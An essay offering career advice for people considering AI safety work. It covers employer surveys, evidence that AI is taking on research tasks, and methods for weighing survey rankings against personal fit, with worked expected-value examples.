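The people MATS interviewed in late 2025 described their current needs and forecast future ones. They expected a growing need for Connectors. They also expected that within two to five years organisations would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work, and more people with research taste, strategic judgement, people skills and the ability to direct AI systems. Only a year has passed, so it is too early to judge these forecasts, but some early evidence is available.

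AI has quickly taken on more research work. Anthropic (September 2026), in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models and covers one company, but the change is in the direction MATS's interviewees expected.

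Research taste may be less safe than they thought. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well Claude Opus 5.5 could choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Claude used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts.

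They also found that models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Projecting that rate backwards puts the best models at perhaps a quarter of the best experts' efficiency when MATS finished its interviews. The interviewees were therefore forecasting demand for a skill at which people were still well ahead of models.

Research taste includes more than choosing the next experiment, and deciding what a whole organisation should study is very different from the eight tasks. Organisations may also want people with good taste to check what AI systems propose. But a student who plans to spend three years learning to pick experiments because employers in 2025 said this skill was hard to find is taking a larger risk than MATS's report suggests.

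The effect on hiring is much less certain than the advance in AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. In AI safety, the June 2026 count of advertisements shows that few jobs were open to beginners, but there is no earlier count to compare it with, and a lack of supervisors would produce the same result. It is therefore an inference that AI has already reduced junior hiring at safety organisations. Any rise in demand for Connectors is also an inference, based for now on what employers told MATS they expected.

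MATS hasn't tested how well its 2024 report held up either. When a reader asked, someone from MATS replied that "we didn't expressly assess" it, but thought that Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers were still useful types, though the emphasis was shifting. AI companies still wanted Iterators, but they expected AI to replace most of those skills within a few years and were looking for people who were partly Connectors or had exceptional research taste. The writer called the predictions "directionally correct, but subject to change" and suggested checking again in two years.

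That impression comes from an organisation with an interest in its own reports, but the reported change is large for such a short time. Connectors had few openings in early 2024, but by late 2025 employers expected to value them more. Someone who gave up an original research agenda in 2024 to become a faster experimenter might reasonably feel that the advice went out of date before they could benefit from the training.

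### Safety teams and auditors promised by 31 December

Government policy has also changed since the latest interviews. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters (December 2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines put into practice voluntary commitments from September, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026) in *What's In A Name?*

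These promises are documented, but we can only infer that they will increase the number of safety jobs. A company can form a team by moving existing staff, and four weeks is too short for the kind of search that took GiveWell six months or more. Since AI companies already fill most implementation jobs with their own engineers, the first teams may include few outsiders.

The auditors could matter more for job seekers. Checking a company's internal controls may require people who can test AI models, others who understand regulation, and experienced ordinary auditors. If audit firms recruit testers from small safety organisations, those organisations will have vacancies to fill. But the firms could just as well give the work to their current staff, and the commitments are voluntary, so the announcement alone isn't enough reason to begin a long auditing qualification. Once the January standards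 are out, a reader can check which skills they require and whether the six companies and their auditors are advertising for them.

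## Weighing a survey against your own fit

Even a recent survey of the right employers leaves out the person reading it. The leaders who want managers have never met her. She may be bad at managing people, or good at it but much better at something else. She can weigh their evidence against her own in five steps:

1. Use surveys and job advertisements to list options.
2. Shrink what the surveys imply about how much more valuable one option is than another.
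3. Gather evidence about how good she would be at each option, starting with the cheapest.
4. Ask employers about the particular job.
5. Choose, and keep a fallback.

In 2018, 80,000 Hours proposed a similar process, in which people list options, run small tests of fit and then try a promising option for several years. It has no equivalent of the second step above, which matters because people can easily give a survey too much weight when its ranking is clear and their knowledge of themselves is vague.

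### Listing options

Surveys are most useful for making the list of options, because an unsuitable option wastes only an afternoon at this stage. A survey can also bring up jobs that a reader had never considered. Few executive coaches would think of managing AI safety research, for example. According to 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), research managers are hard to find, partly because people who care about AI safety usually want to do the research themselves. A good research manager often doesn't need to be a great researcher, and project managers and executive coaches can do the job very well.

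Job advertisements can fill gaps in the surveys. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* analyses the skills required in AI safety and security vacancies on 80,000 Hours' job board over the three years to March 2026. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an analysis in which nearly half of the AI companies' jobs on that board required information security skills, although very few programmes in the field teach them.

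You can rule out other options quickly. Jobs in AI governance often require living in Washington or Brussels, and some government posts require citizenship, a security clearance, or a law or policy degree. A Canadian can cross off a post that requires American citizenship, even if leaders rate policy expertise highly.

### Shrinking the survey's claim

Suppose you estimate from surveys that work using skill A is worth twice as much as work using skill B. This ratio is a guess, because surveys rarely give one and twice as many votes doesn't mean twice the value. Shrinkage means moving an uncertain estimate towards what you would have believed without it. Here, the starting belief is that the two skills are equally valuable, a ratio of 1.

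How far to move depends on the estimate's reliability, a number from 0 to 1 for how much of the reported difference you expect to be real. For ratios, the formula is

shrunken ratio = reported ratio ^ reliability.

If the reliability is 1, the ratio stays at 2, and if it is 0, the ratio becomes 1 and the survey has no effect. A reliability of 0.3 gives 2^0.3, or about 1.23. Because the reliability is used as an exponent, "A is worth twice B" and "B is worth half of A" lead to the same answer.

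Now suppose the reader has evidence that she is 1.5 times as productive in B as in A. She trusts this evidence more than the survey and gives it a reliability of 0.6.

| Comparison | Reported ratio | Reliability | Shrunken ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the work, A over B | 2 | 0.3 | 1.23 |
| Her productivity, B over A | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.28 |

Before shrinking, A is ahead by a third (2 ÷ 1.5). Afterwards, B is ahead by about 4 per cent. All these numbers are invented, and any one of the following changes would put A back in front:

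- The survey's reliability is above 0.35.
- The survey implies that A is worth more than 2.25 times as much as B.
- The reliability of her evidence about herself is below 0.51.
- She appears to be less than 1.41 times as productive in B.

Nobody has measured the reliability of a talent-need survey. For a survey of 25 hand-picked people answering in a hurry, 0.3 seems reasonable, but it is a guess, so readers should try other values. A figure of 0.5 might suit a need that several surveys of different people have found and that also shows up in jobs left unfilled for months. For an old survey of employers unlike the ones a reader would apply to, even 0.1 may be too high.

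B's lead of 4 per cent is much smaller than the likely error in any of these numbers, so she shouldn't regard the choice of B as settled. The calculation is more useful for deciding what to find out next. Her current estimates are 1.23 for A and 1.28 for B. Suppose a month's trial project would show that B is really worth either 1.6 or 0.96, with equal probability. She would choose B in the first case and switch to A in the second, getting 1.415 on average, which is 11 per cent more than if she chose B now.

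She would probably learn less from another survey, since it would share many of the last one's weaknesses. If it moved her estimate of A's value to either 1.33 or 1.13, she would choose A in the first case and stay with B in the second. Her average would be 1.305, a gain of 2 per cent. With these numbers, the test of fit is worth more than five times as much as the survey.

### How well people predict their own performance

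The reader needs better evidence than her own opinion to justify a reliability of 0.6. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses that compared people's ratings of their abilities with test scores, grades or supervisors' evaluations. The average correlation was 0.29, and the six meta-analyses of vocational skills found correlations from 0.19 to 0.36. A separate meta-analysis, *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, found a correlation of 0.32.

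If both ratings and performance follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.29 means that when one person rates herself above another, she is the better performer about 59 per cent of the time. These studies are only a rough guide, because they compare different people, whereas a job seeker is comparing two of her own abilities. But if her only evidence is a feeling that she is 1.5 times as productive in B, using 0.29 as the reliability of that feeling shrinks the estimate to 1.12. Skill A then comes out about 9 per cent ahead.

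Zell and Krizan also found that people judge themselves more accurately when the question is specific and the task is familiar or simple. Someone can predict her success at free throws better than her skill at basketball. "Can I turn this 80-page draft regulation into a two-page memo by Friday?" is therefore a better question than "Would I be good at policy?", and she can check the answer by trying to write the memo.

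In its current career guide, 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* recommends a ladder of tests that starts with the cheapest:

| Test | Time |
|---|---|
| Read about the job and ask a language model what it is like | 2–5 hours |
| Talk to someone who does it | 2 hours |
| Ask a friend for an outside opinion | 2 hours |
| Talk to three more people in the field and read a book or two | 20 hours |
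| Do a project, volunteer or apply for jobs | 1–4 weeks |
| Take an internship or placement, or start graduate study | 2–24 months |

People often skip the small tests of their fit and go straight to a large commitment. 80,000 Hours often meets people who apply for a master's degree to try out economics, when they could have started by reading a textbook.

The conversations should cover your fit for the job as well as what it is like. Structured interviews are among the better predictors of performance, so 80,000 Hours suggests asking people in the field, ideally ones who have hired, which traits matter most and how you compare on them. It also recommends averaging at least five opinions. If one person's opinion had a reliability of 0.3 and the five people made independent mistakes, the average would have a reliability of 0.68. Averaging would help less if all five read the same flattering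 CV, because they would probably make the same mistake.

A project gives better evidence of fit if it resembles the job. Someone considering operations could run the bookings, budget and volunteers for a weekend conference. A would-be research manager could keep three part-time researchers on schedule for a month, and an engineer could try to reproduce a published result. Afterwards, the supervisor can compare the person's work with that of others they have supervised. MATS suggests that mentors assess research taste, speed, communication and independence separately, which would also be more informative for the candidate than general praise.

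A good track record can also mislead unless it is compared with those of people with similar experience. In an example from 80,000 Hours, a student is in the top quarter of a graduate programme from which about half go into academia, which would put her roughly in the top half of academics. Her rate of improvement is probably a better guide to her long-term prospects than her current level.

She can stop testing when her best guess stops changing or when she has used up the time she set aside, even if she still feels very unsure. Medical school would justify months of investigation, while a job she could leave after six weeks would justify much less.

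### Questions for a hiring manager

A hiring manager can answer questions that no survey covers. Some of these only make sense once the employer has met the other candidates, so an applicant should save them for the final stage or for after an offer:

- If I turned the job down, would you hire the runner-up, keep looking or leave the post empty?
- What could I do in the first year that the runner-up couldn't?
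- What would the runner-up probably do instead?
- Who would supervise me, for how many hours a week, and how many other people do they supervise?
- What would stop or be delayed if the post stayed empty for six months?
- What did people who struggled in this job find difficult?
- Would you rather have me or a donation of $50,000 a year? What about $200,000, and what would you spend it on?

The last question is close to one that 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* recommends. Like the survey figures, the answer also reflects how easily the organisation can raise money, so questions about facts are safer. An applicant can't easily check "You'd be a huge asset", but if a manager says that two researchers can't start until someone sets up the payroll, she can assess that loss for herself.

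An employer that can't say who would supervise a new hire may not have thought about it. That is a bad sign for a graduate, though an experienced manager may be the person the employer needs to sort it out.

### Whether an application is worth making

Most readers have no offer yet. For them, the expected gain from applying is

gain = p(m × d − b) − c,

where *p* is the chance of getting an offer, *m* is the value of a unit of work in the role, *d* is how many more units the applicant would produce than the next candidate, *b* is the value of her best alternative and *c* is the cost of trying. The values of the job and the alternative should cover the same period.

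Suppose an applicant would complete three more safety evaluations than the next candidate, each worth $30,000, so *m × d* is $90,000. Her best alternative is worth $40,000, she has a 3 per cent chance of an offer, and applying takes time worth $1,000. The expected gain from applying is 0.03 × ($90,000 − $40,000) − $1,000 = $500. This is small but positive, so she should apply. If her chance were below 2 per cent, she would do better to spend the time on something else.

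Suppose she would first have to retrain, giving up $20,000 of value. If the training is useless for anything else, retraining is worthwhile only if her chance of getting the job is above 40 per cent, because $20,000 ÷ $50,000 = 0.4. Hardly any single job offers odds that high, since 80,000 Hours puts typical acceptance rates at 1 to 10 per cent. If she would stay three times as long, and so gain three times as much, the threshold would fall to 13 per cent. It would also fall if the training made her more useful in other jobs.

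If she applies for ten jobs and has an independent 3 per cent chance at each, her chance of at least one offer is 26 per cent, and the total gain is about $3,100. That is less than ten times $500 because she can accept only one job. The total gain peaks at about $3,400 after 14 applications, because another would cost more than it adds. At these odds, no number of applications would repay $20,000 of retraining. Real chances aren't independent, because whatever puts off one employer may put off the rest.

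The edge *d* is what she would have if she got the offer, not how she compares with the other applicants today. An employer is more likely to choose her if she is better, so an offer is some evidence that her edge is larger than she thought. Someone who puts *d* at zero because she feels average would never apply for anything. 80,000 Hours has met people who got jobs they nearly didn't apply for because they thought they had no hope.

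The formula also leaves out what she learns from applying. 80,000 Hours recommends applying for many jobs as an experiment, arguing that employers have watched many people succeed or fail and are usually the best judges of who will do well. Reaching the final stage three times is useful evidence of fit even without an offer. A single rejection is weak evidence because selection is so unreliable.

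### Whether need or fit should come first

In 2018 80,000 Hours advised people who were a good fit for a key bottleneck to make it their first priority, ahead of earning to give. The advice is easy to misread if you leave out the condition. It applied to a fairly narrow set of people, and 80,000 Hours continued to recommend earning to give or building career capital to those whose skills didn't match. (Career capital means the skills, contacts, credentials and savings that make someone more useful later.)

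In 2019, 80,000 Hours told readers to rely on fit and career capital rather than the dollar figures. It also pointed out that effective altruism organisations filled only about 20 to 40 posts a year. Together, these organisations had fewer openings than a large consultancy, and someone looking for a first consulting job wouldn't plan a career around one firm, so it was worth applying to them alongside other employers.

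In its current guide, 80,000 Hours emphasises fit even more, treating it as a multiplier, and would never recommend a high-impact job to someone who would be bad at it. If a typical worker adds 3 units of impact in one role and 2 in another, someone who is half as productive as that worker in the first and 1.5 times as productive in the second should choose the second, where she would add 3 units instead of 1.5.

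Other recent advice from 80,000 Hours leans towards need. Its *AI safety fieldbuilding* recommends considering work that brings people into the field and supports them, even for readers who strongly fit other AI safety roles. It reports seeing many people leave promising research or policy careers and do more good as fieldbuilders. However, it gives no count of those who moved and did worse, and people notice successful moves more than unsuccessful ones.

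The two pieces of advice are compatible, since total value depends on both need and fit, but they differ on how much need varies between roles. Within one kind of work, it may not vary much. In its career review *AI safety technical research*, 80,000 Hours says that leading research is probably more valuable than contributing to it, but that the good someone does in any of these roles depends mainly on fit. The surveys therefore matter more to someone choosing between research and management than to someone choosing between two research jobs, who can almost ignore them.

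Richard Ngo, who has worked in AI safety, disagreed with part of the 2018 advice. In *The career and the community*, he argued that most effective altruists should spend at least their first few years building career capital, often outside effective altruism organisations. He worried that talk of a "skill gap" would lead readers to neglect contacts and credentials, which often matter as much as skills. His guess, which he called very uninformed, was that a new graduate takes six months to two years to become a net benefit to an employer. He thought it plausible that after some years elsewhere the same person would be more than ten times as valuable.

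Ngo himself raised the objections that people may lose their motivation while working elsewhere and that others may have filled the jobs by the time they return. He expected the number of jobs to grow, especially for people who need little supervision. What employers told MATS in late 2025 supports his last point.

Time is a bigger problem for his argument now than when he wrote it. 80,000 Hours now thinks there is a better than even chance that by 2035 AI will do almost all mental work better than people can. For someone who wants to work on AI safety, a plan to become influential in 2041 is therefore much riskier than spending two years in a demanding job with a good manager.

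Ngo later came to value fit even more. In *Lessons from my time in Effective Altruism*, he concluded that he could never have been world-class as a research engineer or a research scientist, partly because both jobs demand close attention to detail, but that he might be as a philosopher. Philosophers came last in the leader surveys. One career isn't enough evidence that he was right to ignore the ranking, but a survey couldn't measure how much his own abilities differed between the two fields.

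Comparative advantage sometimes favours a role that fits someone less well. In the early days of 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd and his colleague Matt each considered running the organisation or earning to give to fund it. They decided that Todd would be the better chief executive and that Matt could earn more, so Todd took the job. 80,000 Hours thinks this was right even if Todd, considered alone, might have done more good by earning to give.

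The argument depends on other people adjusting their choices to yours. In the earlier example, the best arrangement put Ana in operations and Ben in research. If there is one post of each kind and Ben will take the operations job whatever Ana does, she would add nothing by taking it and should do research. Unlike Todd and Matt, who could talk to each other, a stranger applying to a charity usually can't talk to the other applicants.

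For this reason, 80,000 Hours suggests starting with the role in which you would do most good if nobody reacted to your choice, then adjusting for what you know about others. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you’re best at*, however, argues that situations like Todd and Matt's are rare and that the theory misleads people more often than it helps them. That seems right for anyone who knows nothing about the competition, but it is less convincing when an employer can say who else is available.

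### A graduate choosing what to study

A mathematics graduate has read that leaders want policy experts, and is choosing between a two-year master's degree in AI governance and a degree in statistics. He thinks the governance degree would give him a 20 per cent chance of a job in AI governance, and the statistics degree a 12 per cent chance. Such a job would be worth 100 units to him. Without one, the governance degree would lead to work worth 20 units and the statistics degree to work worth 50.

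The governance degree is worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 20 = 36 units. Statistics is worth 0.12 × 100 + 0.88 × 50 = 56 units, even though it makes the job he wants less likely. The governance degree would be worth more only if it gave him more than a 45 per cent chance of that job. Statistics comes out ahead because it leaves him better off if he doesn't get the job, which is the more likely result either way.

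80,000 Hours gave similar advice in 2019. It usually recommended preparing for these jobs only when the preparation also helps with other careers. Its example was research at a think tank, which can lead to a job at an effective altruism organisation or to a career in policy.

He should also spend a few weeks on policy work before choosing either degree. If he writes three memos, shows them to people who brief officials professionally and finds that he enjoys the work, his estimate of 20 per cent may be too low. If he dreads writing the second memo, he can avoid spending two years training for work he dislikes. He would face competition in technical research too, since *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in the field in 2026.

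### An engineer with an offer

An engineer with 12 years' experience has an offer from a small AI safety organisation. She can ignore *p*, the chance of getting an offer, and *c*, the effort of applying, because she already has the offer. She can also ignore most of the survey findings, because the employer knows more about this job than she could learn from a survey.

After discounting the employer's enthusiasm, she estimates that her work would be worth $200,000 a year after costs, $40,000 more than the runner-up's. If she stays where she is, she can donate $60,000 a year to projects that would use it well. If the organisation would certainly hire the runner-up, she should stay and donate.

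But the hiring manager tells her that they had doubts about the runner-up and might start the search again. She puts the chance that the post would stay empty at 30 per cent. Her expected contribution is then 0.3 × $200,000 + 0.7 × $40,000 = $88,000 a year, so she should take the job. Any chance above one in eight would be enough to justify taking it. Her decision depends on the answer to the first question in the list for hiring managers, which takes about a minute to ask.

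Her record at a large company may not fully carry over. 80,000 Hours mentions a study in which star investment analysts tended to fall in the rankings after another firm hired them away, which suggests that their old teams had contributed to their success. It also cites a headhunting firm's estimate that around 40 per cent of senior hires were gone within 18 months. She could ask for a paid trial of a month or two, or find out whether her present employer would take her back if she wanted to return within a year.

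### An operations manager comparing a job with earning to give

An operations manager at a logistics company can donate $40,000 a year. She has read that AI safety organisations need people like her, and recent sources agree. The career review *Scaling organisations making AI go well* reports that experts see the shortage of chief operating officers and other senior generalists as a significant bottleneck. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* adds that employers want experienced people who are committed to the mission, but mostly find committed juniors or experienced people who don't share their aims.

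There is also a case for staying. 80,000 Hours' *Which careers help the most people?* argues for earning to give on the grounds that many good organisations can easily find keen staff but can't afford to hire them. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* recommends that some readers keep this option on their shortlist. But in a recent 80,000 Hours interview, Luke Muehlhauser, who leads AI governance grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, said many of the new organisations he wants to see could get substantial funding and lack only people willing to build them. A reader who cares most about AI governance should therefore give more weight to the job than one who cares most about global health, where money is scarcer.

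How well she fits her present career also matters a great deal. *Have we forgotten about earning to give*, which argues that the option is seriously underrated, describes a technology worker in London who spends €45,000 a year. He can give €10,000 if he takes home €55,000. If he becomes good enough to take home €100,000, he can give €55,000, which is more than five times as much from less than double the income. If the operations manager expects a large promotion, she should use her future donations in the comparison, adjusted for the chance that the promotion doesn't come.

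She applies, which takes her a few evenings, and reaches the final two. The other finalist is a former finance director. The employer thinks he would add $150,000 a year and she would add $120,000, so on absolute fit he should get the job. But he has told the employer that if he isn't hired, he would return to finance and donate $100,000 a year.

| Who takes the job | Value in the job | Other finalist's donation | Total |
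|---|---|---|---|
| The operations manager | $120,000 | $100,000 | $220,000 |
| The finance director | $150,000 | $40,000 | $190,000 |

If he keeps his word, it is better for her to take the job, even though he would do it better. If he would give less than $70,000, he should take it and she should keep donating. But donating isn't always the better choice for high earners. 80,000 Hours knew of people doing direct work who could have donated more than $500,000 a year, and thought that some people with similar earning power should still do direct work.

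She can't verify what the finance director would do, and the employer may not tell her. Without that information, she should go back to the simpler method of comparing her lead over the next candidate with her $40,000. She has kept her job, so if the offer goes to him, she can continue donating and apply again when another organisation needs someone to run it.
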